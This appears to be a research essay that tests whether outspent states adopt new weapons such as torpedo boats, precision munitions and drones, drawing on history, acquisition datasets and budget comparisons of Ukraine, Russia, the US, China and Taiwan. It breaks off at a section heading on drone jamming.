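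Aube became navy minister in January 1886. He stopped work on four battleships and asked for 170 torpedo boats and gunboats, 16 cruisers and three armoured ships to act as mother ships for the torpedo boats. To test his theory, he had torpedo boats make a winter voyage from France's Atlantic ports to Toulon in the Mediterranean, then exercise against battleships in the summer. They proved nimble enough to get within firing range but couldn't stay at sea for more than a few days. The organisers had arranged for the two sides to meet, so the exercises didn't show whether torpedo boats could find a fleet for themselves. Nor did they fully explore how a fleet could stop the boats. Aube left office in May 1887, and his successor cancelled a more ambitious exercise planned for that summer.

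Britain had begun working on countermeasures before Aube took office. In 1876 an Admiralty committee recommended hanging metal nets from spars around battleships, and the navy tried them the next year, but they suited only stationary ships. Quick-firing guns protected moving ships. An early Whitehead torpedo had an advertised range of about 400 metres in good conditions (Madsen 2021, *French Torpedo Development before 1914*), so a boat had to come very close before firing. At 20 knots, it would be under fire for more than a minute and a half while crossing the last kilometre.

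The navy also needed ships that could hunt torpedo boats. Its first attempt, the "torpedo catcher" of the 1880s, was too slow, according to Salon's *The invention of the military-industrial complex* (2014), an excerpt from a history of the torpedo. The destroyer followed in the early 1890s. *The British torpedo-boat destroyer "Havock"* (*Engineering*, January 1894) describes a ship 180 feet long with four quick-firing guns and three torpedo tubes. A destroyer could thus sink torpedo boats and do their job, and it did that job better in rough seas because it was larger. France built its first destroyer in 1899.

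Torpedo boats were thus a serious threat to battleships for about fifteen years before Britain had a good defence against them, and France was never the only country with torpedoes. Whitehead's first customer, the Austrian navy, could not afford exclusive rights. Britain signed a contract in 1871, two years before France began making torpedoes, and Whitehead's original factory eventually sold them to 23 countries. Britain also outspent France, and in 1889 it committed to a fleet at least equal to those of any two other countries combined.

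The French navy wasted some of the opportunity. Inspectors found poor equipment and badly trained crews in the torpedo flotillas. Twenty navy ministers held office between December 1887 and February 1906, each with different ideas. An 1890 building programme included 220 small torpedo boats but left out the mother ships and overseas coaling stations that would have let France fight far from its coast.

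The weakness of this approach became clear in 1898, when French and British expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile and both countries prepared for war. Canuel judges that French torpedo boats could have raided the English coast but could not have stopped Britain from supplying its troops through Egypt. France withdrew. Dreadnoughts were a new type of battleship armed entirely with big guns, and by 1914 France had four and Britain had 31.

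The torpedo had a more lasting effect on British strategy than the torpedo boat did. Britain had traditionally stationed warships just off enemy ports, but torpedoes made this too dangerous. At the Battle of Tsushima in 1905, Japanese torpedo boats sank two Russian battleships and lost only three boats, according to Navy League. *What does the French ‘Jeune Ecole’ theory teach us* (Vallery-Radot, 2025) cites the same battle as proof that large battleships were decisive. The two accounts are compatible, because the torpedo craft did most of their damage at night, after the guns of Japan's larger ships had broken up the Russian fleet.

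In the First World War, German submarines brought Britain close to defeat by sinking its merchant ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are Mahan and Corbett Still Relevant?* treats this as the fulfilment of the Jeune École's vision. Dahl (2005) warns in *Net-centric before Its Time* that military reformers may be right too early. Acting too early is expensive for a weaker state, which may not be able to afford a second fleet when the technology is ready.

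### Nuclear weapons against a larger army

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main allies in Western Europe, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021). President Eisenhower thought that tripling the American force would cripple the economy, and the European allies could not or would not do much more. His administration instead threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. American officials later called this the First Offset.

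The United States was much richer than the Soviet Union. It could have afforded a bigger army but judged the price too high, so it competed in technology, where it was ahead. Any state, not just a weak one, may therefore want an offset if matching its rival would be unusually expensive, whether because it is poor or because, like the United States, it has high wages and voters who dislike conscription. To support the hypothesis about weaker states, a researcher must show that having fewer resources than a rival leads to such bets, not just having fewer soldiers or tanks.

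The Soviet Union responded by building nuclear forces that were large and well protected enough to survive an attack, which made it hard to believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a minor act of aggression. The US Army had reorganised its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield, but it abandoned the new structure by the early 1960s because it was hard to command and relied on weapons the army didn't yet have. President Kennedy replaced Eisenhower's strategy, which had lasted less than a decade, with "flexible response", which gave the United States more options short of nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence more broadly continued. Since the Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, nobody can say whether Eisenhower's strategy would have worked, or whether it was needed.

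### Egypt's missiles in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal into Sinai, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Egypt had the larger army, but Israel had better pilots and tank crews. Soviet missiles let Egypt avoid matching its own pilots and tank crews against Israel's. Anti-aircraft batteries on the Egyptian side of the canal covered the crossing, and soldiers carried the Sagger, a missile that could destroy a tank up to three kilometres away. Israeli tanks counterattacked on 8 October with little infantry or artillery support and suffered heavy losses. Over the whole war, casualties in armoured units reached 50 per cent, according to Gentile and colleagues.

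The Sagger's operator had to steer the missile with a joystick, through a wire that unspooled behind it, for up to about 25 seconds. Israeli crews learned to exploit this weakness by watching for the launch, shooting at the operator's position and driving behind smoke. They also began to move with infantry and mortars again, which could force the missile teams to take cover.

The anti-aircraft missiles protected Egyptian troops only near the canal. On 14 October Egypt sent tanks beyond that cover and lost more than 200 of them in a day. The following night Israeli troops crossed to the west side of the canal and began to overrun the missile batteries, which let Israeli aircraft operate more freely.

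Egypt's advantage in the 1973 war lasted about ten days. That was nearly enough, because Egypt aimed to take a strip of land under missile cover and force a negotiation, not to defeat Israel outright. A short-lived offset can be worthwhile if the war aims are modest. Israel took longer to find a dependable answer to anti-aircraft missiles. In June 1982 Israel, then the stronger side, used drones to locate and deceive Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, and destroyed most of them in one day.

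The 1973 war is good evidence that cheap guided weapons can help an outmatched army, but we can infer little from it about how weaker states spend their money. Egypt imported its missiles from the Soviet Union, which also supplied its tanks and aircraft, so its arsenal depended on what the Soviets would provide as well as what Egypt wanted.

### Precision weapons against Soviet tanks

American planners studied the 1973 war closely because both sides had used equipment much like that of the American and Soviet armies. The United States could no longer rely on its nuclear lead. In 1979 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told Congress that Soviet capability for a nuclear offensive already exceeded America's. The Soviet Union and its allies also still had more troops and tanks in Europe.

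The Soviet army planned to attack in waves. The first would break into NATO's defences, and the second echelon would pour through the gaps. From the mid-1970s the United States developed ways to hit the second echelon before it arrived. Radar and other sensors would find it far behind the front, communications networks would pass on its location, and guided weapons would strike it. Stealth aircraft could get past Soviet air defences. William Perry, who helped to design the strategy at the Pentagon, told Congress in 1978 that the United States could deter war without competing "tank for tank, missile for missile". The strategy became known as the Second Offset. In 1982 the US Army published a doctrine for using the new weapons, called AirLand Battle.

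The plan depended on American wealth. Andrew Marshall, a defence strategist, had argued in 1972 that the United States should try to raise Soviet costs, since a poorer rival that tried to keep up would have to make painful choices. He was applying the cost-exchange argument on behalf of the richer side. The American defence budget grew by over 40 per cent in real terms between 1980 and 1986.

The two armies never fought a war that tested the Second Offset. In 1991 an American-led coalition used many of the new weapons against Iraq, whose army was the world's fourth largest, and won within six weeks with few losses. Perry thought the result confirmed a revolution in American military power. Other analysts also credited Iraq's weakness and the coalition's leadership and supplies. The coalition was far richer than Iraq, so its victory can't show what such weapons do for the weaker side.

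Rivals responded by acquiring precision weapons too. *While We Can (2015)* describes how America's adversaries invested for decades in guided weapons and the networks that control them. By 2014 China and Russia had long-range missiles and air defences that could keep American forces at a distance. America's lead had lasted more than twenty years after the Gulf War, far longer than in any of the earlier cases. The Soviet Union's collapse must explain part of this, because it removed the rival best able to copy the weapons.

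### The Third Offset and autonomy

In November 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched what became known as the Third Offset. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) records his warning that the United States could no longer take its dominance at sea, in the air or in space for granted. His deputy, Robert Work, led the effort and hoped to regain the advantage through AI, machine learning and uncrewed vehicles. According to CNA's *AI and Autonomy*, the strategy was also meant to make up for a shrinking force. Work was sometimes flexible about which technologies the military used, as long as it linked them to new ways of fighting.

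The Pentagon had funded most of the technology behind the two earlier offsets, but by 2014 commercial firms led in AI, and many in Silicon Valley had little interest in selling to the military. Commercial technology tends to spread quickly, so a lasting advantage was less likely. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, thought it "not obvious" that autonomy and AI would offset anything and doubted that the United States would keep a lead in them.

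Work's initiative wound down in 2017 and 2018. Gentile and colleagues judged that it had changed how the Pentagon thought about China and Russia, and that its ideas shaped the 2018 National Defense Strategy. They found it too early to tell whether the initiative's technologies had offset anything. Very large American budgets for autonomous weapons came years later.

The United States, the world's biggest military spender, named autonomy as a way to offset rivals years before Ukraine and Russia were launching drones in the thousands. This counts against any version of the hypothesis in which weaker states turn to autonomy first.

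### What a handful of cases can show

These cases are not a random sample. Nobody called Eisenhower's strategy the First Offset in the 1950s, and only a few officials used the word "offset" for its successor in the 1970s. According to Gentile and colleagues, supporters of the Third Offset popularised the sequence to present their own plan as the next success. One former intelligence official told Gentile's team that this "myth" helped Work to inspire people.

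Such selection can greatly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose that states make 100 bets on new weapons and 25 succeed. If historians remember 80 per cent of the successes but 20 per cent of the failures, they will write about 20 successes and 15 failures. A reader would conclude that such bets succeed 57 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 25 per cent. The bias doesn't always favour success, since the Jeune École is a famous failure, but dramatic successes and failures are both more likely to become case studies than a state that bought a few torpedo boats and never used them.

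Georgetown Security Studies Review calls individual examples a flimsy basis for predicting which side autonomous weapons will favour, and suggests counting how often past technologies helped one side more than the other. That would test who gains from new weapons, but testing whether weaker states bet on them would require a different count, one that includes weaker states that bought ordinary weapons and stronger states that bought new ones. For example, a study of France alone would miss the large numbers of torpedo boats that Britain ordered in 1884.

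A few cases can disprove a general claim, and the American offsets disprove the claim that only weaker states seek offsets. Torpedo boats show that a cheap weapon aimed at a rival's most expensive weapons may not stay effective for long.

Studying one country over time also avoids some of the problem, because its rival and geography stay the same while its policy changes. France's enthusiasm for torpedo boats rose under Aube in 1886 and fell after Fashoda, when a programme of 1900 put battleships first again. It rose again between 1902 and 1905, when a left-leaning government's navy minister cancelled large ships and ordered more torpedo boats. Britain remained far stronger at sea throughout, so the gap between the two navies can't explain these swings. Party politics explains them better. Radical deputies saw the battleship as a symbol of an oppressive naval leadership, and Vallery-Radot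 adds that local politicians liked a programme that gave work to small shipyards along the coast.

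## Cross-country data on who acquires drones and who spends on them

Histories of offsets mostly leave out weaker states that faced a strong rival and bought ordinary weapons. Datasets that cover every country include these states, which makes it possible to test whether states are more likely to acquire drones when their rivals outspend them. There is much less data on autonomous weapons, because researchers have tracked drones far more carefully than the software inside them.

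### Who acquires armed drones

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, compiled the first systematic data on which countries acquire uncrewed aircraft. They found that the spread of drones depends on both countries' interest in having them and their capacity to get them. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones, and a country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones.

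A state can be under threat without being outspent by its rival. The territorial dispute between India and Pakistan threatens both countries, although India has far more money. The finding on capacity is that richer states are more likely to acquire drones, at least the most advanced ones.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, followed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and distinguished between pursuing them and obtaining them. Security threats again helped to explain who acquired drones. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference through 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the export market. Status-seeking states were also more likely to pursue them, which supports the prestige explanation.

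*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, a 2020 article by the same three researchers that Al Majalla reprinted, reports that non-democracies were over eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones from 2011 to 2019. DroneXL (2020), a news site, gave the ratio as four when the article came out. Only 18 countries acquired armed drones from 2011 to 2019, so the ratio depends on a few cases. If the world had equal numbers of democracies and non-democracies, a ratio of eight would mean that 16 of the 18 were non-democracies, and a ratio of four would mean 14 or 15.

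Export rules explain why the Chinese drones went mainly to non-democracies. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, restricts exports of systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometres. It was written for missiles but also covered large drones, and the United States sold armed ones only to France between 2011 and 2019. China is not a member, says its export models fall just below the threshold, and attaches fewer conditions to their use. Eleven of the 18 new owners bought from China, and nine of those were non-democracies at the time.

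This fits an explanation based on access to foreign weapons better than one based on weakness. The arrival of a new supplier changed who bought drones but not how far any buyer trailed its rival. But some outspent states may have wanted armed drones for years and been unable to get them until China began selling.

Neither study's main findings include a rival's larger budget. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schornig consider it too crude to say that rich states lead in drones because they can afford to. Even the American defence budget has limits, they point out, and in 2004 the US Army cancelled the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, in favour of drones that were then slower and less advanced. A rich state may therefore also choose drones to save money.

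### Two centuries of new weapons

A dataset covering a much longer period does include wealth and power. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each state adopted 29 kinds of weapon between 1816 and 2023, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. The journal version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 kinds and adds ballistic missiles.

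Their measure is the adoption lag, the number of years between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a particular state. France adopted a field gun with a recoil mechanism in 1898 and Germany followed in 1904, so Germany's lag was six years. Hariri and Wingender then estimated

lag = state effect + weapon effect − β × conditions + error

The weapon effect accounts for whatever makes one weapon spread faster than another, such as its price. The state effect, included only in the last version, accounts for whatever makes one state consistently quick or slow to adopt. Each condition is either met or not, so β is how many years sooner a state adopts if it meets the condition. The estimates come from over 1,000 state-weapon pairs.

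| Condition | Years sooner, taken alone | With all five conditions | With state effects added |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's introduction | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted it within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Material capabilities above the world median | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| GDP per person above the world median | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3 (not significant) |
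| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |

The index of material capabilities combines population, industry, energy use, soldiers and military spending. In the middle column, states above the median in both capabilities and income adopted new weapons about nine years sooner than states below the median in both. Over two centuries, stronger and richer states have generally adopted new weapons first.

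The last column includes state effects, so it in effect compares each state with its own record. A state adopted weapons faster when it was at war or when a neighbour had them, while wealth and power no longer made a clear difference. Hariri and Wingender warn against concluding that wealth doesn't matter, because countries' ranking by wealth changes slowly and the state effects absorb most of its influence. The breech-loading rifle is an example of war speeding adoption. Only a few of Prussia's allies had copied it before Prussia defeated Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866, but by 1870 almost every state had one.

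These results count against a general rule that weaker states adopt new weapons first, but they don't directly test whether states adopt them to offset stronger rivals. They compare a state with the world median, not with its rival, so Russia counts as strong even though NATO spends eight times as much. The regression also omits states that never adopted a weapon, and it leaves out armed drones because they are still spreading. Cheap drones may spread more like rifles, which nearly every state bought, than like tanks and jets, which many small states did without.

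Hariri and Wingender also examined whether better weapons win wars, which affects how much a weaker state can gain from an offset. The side that attacked first won 70 per cent of the 103 wars between states in their data. In a model that includes both weapons and material capabilities, an attacker with neither advantage won about 43 per cent of the time. Superior weapons added 29 percentage points and superior capabilities added 24. By that estimate, a weaker attacker with more advanced weapons would win about 72 per cent of its wars. This is only a correlation, and it probably overstates how much the weapons helped, because states tend to start wars they expect to win.

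A direct test of the hypothesis would need an equation more like this:

drone share = a + b × ln(R ÷ M) + c × war + d × capacity

M is the state's own military spending, and R is the spending of a rival the researcher names in advance. The hypothesis predicts that b is greater than zero, so each doubling of R/M would raise the drone share by 0.69b, with war and capacity held constant. If the states that bet most heavily are outspent but skilled, the equation would also need a term that multiplies the gap by capacity.

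Russia and Ukraine are a useful pair for such a test because they are in the same war. Russia spends 2.26 times as much as Ukraine, so ln(R ÷ M) is 0.82 for Ukraine and −0.82 for Russia. If they had equal capacity and each treated the other as its main rival, their drone shares would differ by about 1.63b. The two shares would then give a very rough estimate of b.

### What a count of armed drones misses

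*States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), which the British monitoring group Drone Wars UK updated in November, lists 54 states. MALE drones are large, reusable drones that fly at medium altitude for many hours. The group's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) put the total at 48 in March 2025. Eight more states are close to having armed MALE drones. Turkey, now the main exporter, has supplied 24 countries with their first armed drones since the start of 2021.

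The list allows a rough comparison of named rivals. Consider six familiar pairs in which one side has clearly less to spend:

| Weaker state | Stronger rival | Which has armed MALE drones |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Turkey | Stronger only |
| Armenia | Azerbaijan | Stronger only |
| Taiwan | China | Stronger only |
| Morocco | Algeria | Both |
| Ukraine | Russia | Both |
| Pakistan | India | Weaker only |

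Only Pakistan and India fit the pattern of the weaker side acquiring armed drones while the stronger one doesn't. Even there, India wanted them too. It spent more than a decade trying to develop its own before giving up in 2024, and it has signed a contract for 31 American ones, with delivery expected in 2029. Pakistan could buy from China. Six hand-picked pairs can't settle the question, but they give the hypothesis little support.

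Armed MALE drones are a poor proxy for autonomy because most of them are remotely controlled. In 2026, for example, crews at a base in Belgium flew two Belgian drones that had taken off from Sicily to patrol the Mediterranean. The MALE category also excludes the Harpy, which finds its own targets, as well as one-way attack drones and FPV drones. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reports in its *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) that loitering munitions, which circle in search of a target and then dive on it, date from the late 1980s but attracted wide interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020.

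The list can be misleading. Ukraine is on it because of its Turkish TB2 drones, which it used heavily in the first months of the invasion. Observers have seen few, if any, of them since August 2022. An analyst who relied on the list would give Ukraine the same score as the Maldives, which has three TB2s for patrolling the sea, and would miss the small drones that now carry out most of Ukraine's strikes.

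A country can also own drones without being able to use them. Drone Wars UK thinks contractors may have flown Azerbaijan's drones in 2020 and probably fly the drones at an airbase in eastern Libya. It suggests that Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige. Jordan bought six drones from China in 2016, was unhappy with them and put them up for sale.

Other datasets use wider definitions but have different gaps. CNAS counted 633 transfers of military drones of all sizes between 1995 and September 2023. The count covers drones acquired from abroad, including through sales, leases and gifts, so it would miss the drones that matter most for the hypothesis, which are those that Ukraine, Russia, China and Iran make for themselves.

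African states have procured 1,959 drones, more than half of them since 2020, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Many of these governments, including those of Mali, Nigeria and Burkina Faso, use drones against insurgents. Because the governments are richer than the insurgents, these purchases provide little evidence about whether weaker states use drones to offset stronger rivals.

Published totals also differ widely because they use different definitions. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries with armed military drones, more than twice the number on the Drone Wars UK list. Lawfare cites a count of 40 states that used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018. Growth could look slow or very fast depending on whether a researcher counts ownership or use, and large drones or all drones.

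The closest thing to a dataset on autonomy comes from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. It tracks existing weapons and weapons in development that have features relevant to autonomy. Such a catalogue can show that a design exists, but to test the hypothesis, a researcher would also need to know how many each state has bought and whether its soldiers turn on the autonomous functions.

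### How much of their budgets states spend on drones

Spending is a better measure of effort than ownership, because it distinguishes a state that buys three drones from one that buys three million. But governments publish different kinds of figures: requests (money a ministry asks for), contracts (money promised for particular goods) and outlays (money already spent). The table compares the available figures with total military spending.

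| State | Sum for uncrewed systems | Kind of figure | Total for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | $15.8 billion | Contracts from the first half of 2026, doubled | $84.1 billion, estimated spending in 2025 | 19% |
| Ukraine | $15.8 billion | The same | About $100 billion, proposed 2026 budget | 16% |
| United States | $225.9 million | Funding for its autonomous warfare group, fiscal 2026 | About $1,060 billion, budget for fiscal 2026 | 0.02% |
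| United States | $54.6 billion | Request for the same group, fiscal 2027 | $1,500 billion, total request | 3.6% |
| United States | $75 billion | Request for all drones and defences against them, fiscal 2027 | $1,500 billion, total request | 5% |
| Russia | $0.7 billion | Estimate for Shahed-type drones only, at the launch rate of late 2024 | $190 billion, estimated spending in 2025 | 0.4% |
| China | Unknown | | $336 billion, estimated spending in 2025 | Unknown |
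| Turkey | Unknown | | $30 billion, estimated spending in 2025 | Unknown |
| Iran | Unknown | | $7.4 billion, estimated spending in 2025 | Unknown |

The estimates of total spending in 2025 come from SIPRI. Its figures for Turkey and Iran are as reported by Daily Sabah and by Arab News in *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze*.

Ukraine's figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). The contracts for January to June totaled 333.6 billion hryvnias, or $7.9 billion at the rate OSW used for the 2026 budget. Ukraine will pay some of the money after the year ends.

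The second row uses a larger denominator because Ukraine's original budget for 2026 was too small. OSW called it unrealistic when President Zelensky signed it, noting that parliament had amended the previous year's budget three times, mostly to pay for defence. The government later proposed raising defence funding by more than 50 per cent, according to Ukraine's parliament (Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine, 2026). Adding half to the original 2.8 trillion hryvnias gives 4.2 trillion, or about $100 billion.

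Figures of about €30 billion for Ukraine's drones in 2026 have also circulated. At the pace of the first half, Ukraine's own contracts would total about €14 billion for the year. Allies' direct purchases, which were about €1.6 billion in the first four months, would add nearly €5 billion if they continued at that rate, leaving a gap of about €11 billion. To reach €30 billion through its own contracts, Ukraine would have to sign contracts worth more than three times as much in the second half of the year as in the first.

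Defence money from a European Union loan could be mistaken for drone spending. Roksolana Pidlasa, who chairs the budget committee of Ukraine's parliament, said the country expected €45 billion of the loan in 2026, of which €31.8 billion would go to defence. That sum pays for weapons of every kind and for soldiers' wages, so counting it as drone spending would give a figure close to €30 billion, roughly double the true one.

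The estimate for Russia covers only one-way attack drones. At the launch rate of late 2024, Russia would use about 21,000 of them a year, which would cost $735 million at $35,000 each. The estimate leaves out FPV drones, reconnaissance drones, research and factories, so the true share must be higher, perhaps many times higher.

To match Ukraine's share, Russia would have to spend about $36 billion a year on drones, enough for roughly a million Shaheds. If it spent the same amount as Ukraine, its share would be about 8 per cent, less than half of Ukraine's, because its budget is larger. Ukraine therefore probably devotes the larger share, as the hypothesis predicts. But a poorer country could also end up with a larger share without trying to offset a stronger rival, if both armies need roughly the same number of drones to hold the same front line.

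The share of Iran's military spending that goes to drones would depend heavily on how many it makes. At the Russian price, 10,000 Shaheds would cost $350 million, which is nearly 5 per cent of Iran's military spending but about 0.2 per cent of Russia's. Drone companies' sales would be a misleading guide to Turkey's own spending because they include drones bought by foreign customers. CNAS found that Turkey made 65 per cent of the armed drone sales by the three largest exporters since 2018.

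The comparison between Ukraine and the United States looks clearer. Even if Congress granted the whole request, the American share would be a quarter to a third of Ukraine's. The gap remains on the other measure, the share of weapons bought. The Congressional Research Service puts the American request for buying and developing weapons at about $757 billion, and the $75 billion for drones and counter-drone systems is about 10 per cent of that. Ukraine's share is between a third and 70 per cent on most readings of its budget.

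But war could explain that difference on its own. Ukraine faced a far richer Russia before the 2022 invasion, yet according to Drone Wars UK it had ordered only 36 TB2s by then. It bought far more drones after the invasion, while Russia's lead in military spending shrank. If the gap between the two budgets were the main cause, Ukraine should have bought the most drones when the gap was widest.

The table also covers drones in general, not autonomous weapons specifically. FPV drones are the largest category in Ukraine's drone contracts, and most of them need a pilot for the whole flight. The American request is smaller as a share but is targeted more directly at autonomy. A ranking by autonomous weapons alone might therefore put the United States ahead.

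### The American request and what became of it

The American money goes to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the earlier Replicator programme. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator in 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It was meant to supply thousands of cheap drones that commanders could accept losing, particularly in the Pacific. The United States was trying to offset the greater numbers of a poorer rival.

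Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that the successor group, DAWG, works with companies, tests their systems, and looks for software that can coordinate many autonomous vehicles at once. The entire request is for research and development. A general who helped present it said the Pentagon could buy some weapons with this money, but would not settle on one design and order it in bulk for years. Ukraine's contracts, by contrast, are for drones that its units will use up within months.

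The request was about 240 times what the group received the year before, but only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, then acting as the Pentagon's comptroller, said officials put fast-changing technology and one-off increases in the reconciliation request because that money would be more flexible. This makes the request look more like a one-time increase than a permanent change in the American budget.

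Congress did not follow the plan. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported in August that none of the spending bills counted the reconciliation money. The bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved gives the group $1 billion, about 0.09 per cent of the total reported in Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Approve $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill Amid Reconciliation Uncertainty*. That bill is not law, and the last sum the group reportedly received was the $225.9 million for fiscal 2026.

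That tiny share understates American spending on drones, because other parts of the military buy them too. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the total request for drones and counter-drone technology at $75 billion, which leaves about $20 billion outside the group. If Congress provided all of that $20 billion through the regular bill, plus the group's $1 billion, the total would be about 2 per cent of the House committee's bill. The American share for fiscal 2027 could therefore range from about 2 to 5 per cent, depending on whether a reconciliation bill passes.

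The United States has also shown interest in ways that cost less. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed a bill that permits a separate combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the 2025 National Security Strategy promises that the United States will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Whether American spending will match this ambition depends on Congress.

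### China, outspent but not out-produced

In 2025 China spent about 35 per cent as much on its military as the United States did, so it is the weaker of the two by budget. Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", with AI taking over much of the work of finding targets, planning operations and controlling weapons. They divide modern war into successive stages based on machines, then information networks, then AI. A country that is behind in the earlier stages could hope to overtake its rival by reaching the AI stage first.

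The idea that weaker states would bet on autonomous weapons has some logic, because the United States, like Britain with its battleships, has invested heavily in crewed aircraft and large ships that a new technology might replace. StrategyPage's *Weapons* reports that China is developing systems that would let dozens of drones coordinate an attack without human input. It adds that budgets in this field are classified, so nobody outside the government can say whether China devotes a larger share of its spending to it than the United States does.

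The timing fits the leapfrogging explanation less well. If China was reacting to American plans, as Boulanin and Verbruggen thought, it was a follower. A follower may still overtake its rival, but its motive could be fear of falling further behind, and a richer state would have the same motive.

China's strongest advantage in drones is its manufacturing capacity. Singer and Van Oudenaren (2025), in *China's Burgeoning Drone Arsenal Shows Power of Civil-Military Fusion*, expect that China would use drones on an unprecedented scale in a war over Taiwan because of its large civilian drone industry, which the state has built up with military uses in mind. They think this capacity would matter even more in a long war. China's reliance on drones reflects its ability to produce and adopt them rather than an attempt to compensate for weakness.

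According to CNAS (2024), the United States would need drones with long range and endurance in a war over Taiwan, and these inevitably cost more than the ones used in Ukraine. China could launch much cheaper drones from its own coast. CNAS describes the United States as betting that it can out-innovate China, and cites Ukraine as a warning. Ukraine has repeatedly pioneered new ways of using drones, but Russia has adapted quickly and produced drones on a scale that Ukraine can't match.

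China and the United States can each claim to be offsetting the other, because China spends less in total and the United States would probably have fewer drones where the fighting took place. The hypothesis is about total resources, so only China's behaviour could support it. To show that it does, researchers would need to know how much China spends on autonomy and show that this spending responds to the American lead in total spending, not simply to China's ability to make drones cheaply.

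### Taiwan's missing bet

Taiwan should be one of the best cases for the hypothesis. China outspends it many times over, has threatened to take the island by force, and would have to bring its army across a strait where cheap weapons could attack its ships. Taiwan ranks 22nd in the world for military spending, so it isn't poor, and it has an advanced electronics industry.

Taiwan's record with large drones is nevertheless weak. Its own design, the Teng Yun, seemed to stall after one of two test aircraft crashed in February 2021, but another crash two years later showed that flights had resumed. The United States approved the sale of four SeaGuardian drones to Taiwan in 2020. The first two arrived in mid-2026, and Drone Wars UK understands that they are unarmed. Taiwan is still listed only among states close to having armed MALE drones.

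These aircraft would not be the best choice for a weaker state. They are large, expensive and easy for modern air defences to shoot down, which is why American officials and Ukrainian pilots argued against sending similar ones to Ukraine. Taiwan could reasonably skip them and spend heavily on small drones, uncrewed boats and one-way attack weapons, none of which the list includes. To match Ukraine's 19 per cent, Taiwan would have to spend about $3.5 billion a year on uncrewed systems.

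If Taiwan's total turned out to be far below that, there could be several reasons. Its army is not using up drones in combat and has no battlefield data on which ones work. It had to wait six years for the American aircraft. It may also count on American help or, as in Liu's model of a race, think the gap with China is too wide for a gamble to close. Only the last reason would be compatible with the idea that weakness drives such bets, and only because in Liu's model a state can be too weak to bet.

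## Ukraine and Russia as adopters in the same war

Ukraine is both poorer than the United States and fighting for its survival, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of weakness from the effect of war. Russia is a better comparison. Since 2022 the Ukrainian and Russian armies have fought on the same ground, jammed each other's drones and built their own from many of the same commercial parts, but Russia has more than twice Ukraine's military budget and many more soldiers. If being outspent drives a state towards autonomous weapons, Ukraine should have turned to them sooner or more heavily than Russia did. If both turned to them in much the same way, a pressure they share is the likelier cause. The comparison is imperfect because each army copies the other, so one side's choices partly explain the other's.

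### Drones in place of shells and soldiers

FPV drones spread through the Ukrainian army as a substitute for artillery. In the winter of 2023–24, while a large American aid package was stuck in Congress, Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells, and Russian guns fired several times as many. An FPV drone could destroy many of the same targets, and a workshop could assemble one from civilian parts for a few hundred dollars. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised a million drones for the coming year. Ukrainian companies made about 2 million in 2024, more than 1.5 million of them FPV drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025).

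Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, once advised the Ukrainian government. She interviewed dozens of people, including Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American arms manufacturers. Most of her figures therefore come from one side in the war or from companies that sell to it.

Ukrainian officials told Bondar that their central aim was to replace soldiers in direct combat with machines, because Russia had so many more people to lose. Ukraine had no written strategy for this, but commanders shared the idea widely enough for it to guide what they bought. Mass-produced FPV drones kept pilots out of the front trench, but each strike still took a crew of several people, and most strikes failed. Pilots told Bondar that small FPV missions succeeded about 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

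### Jamming and the lost link

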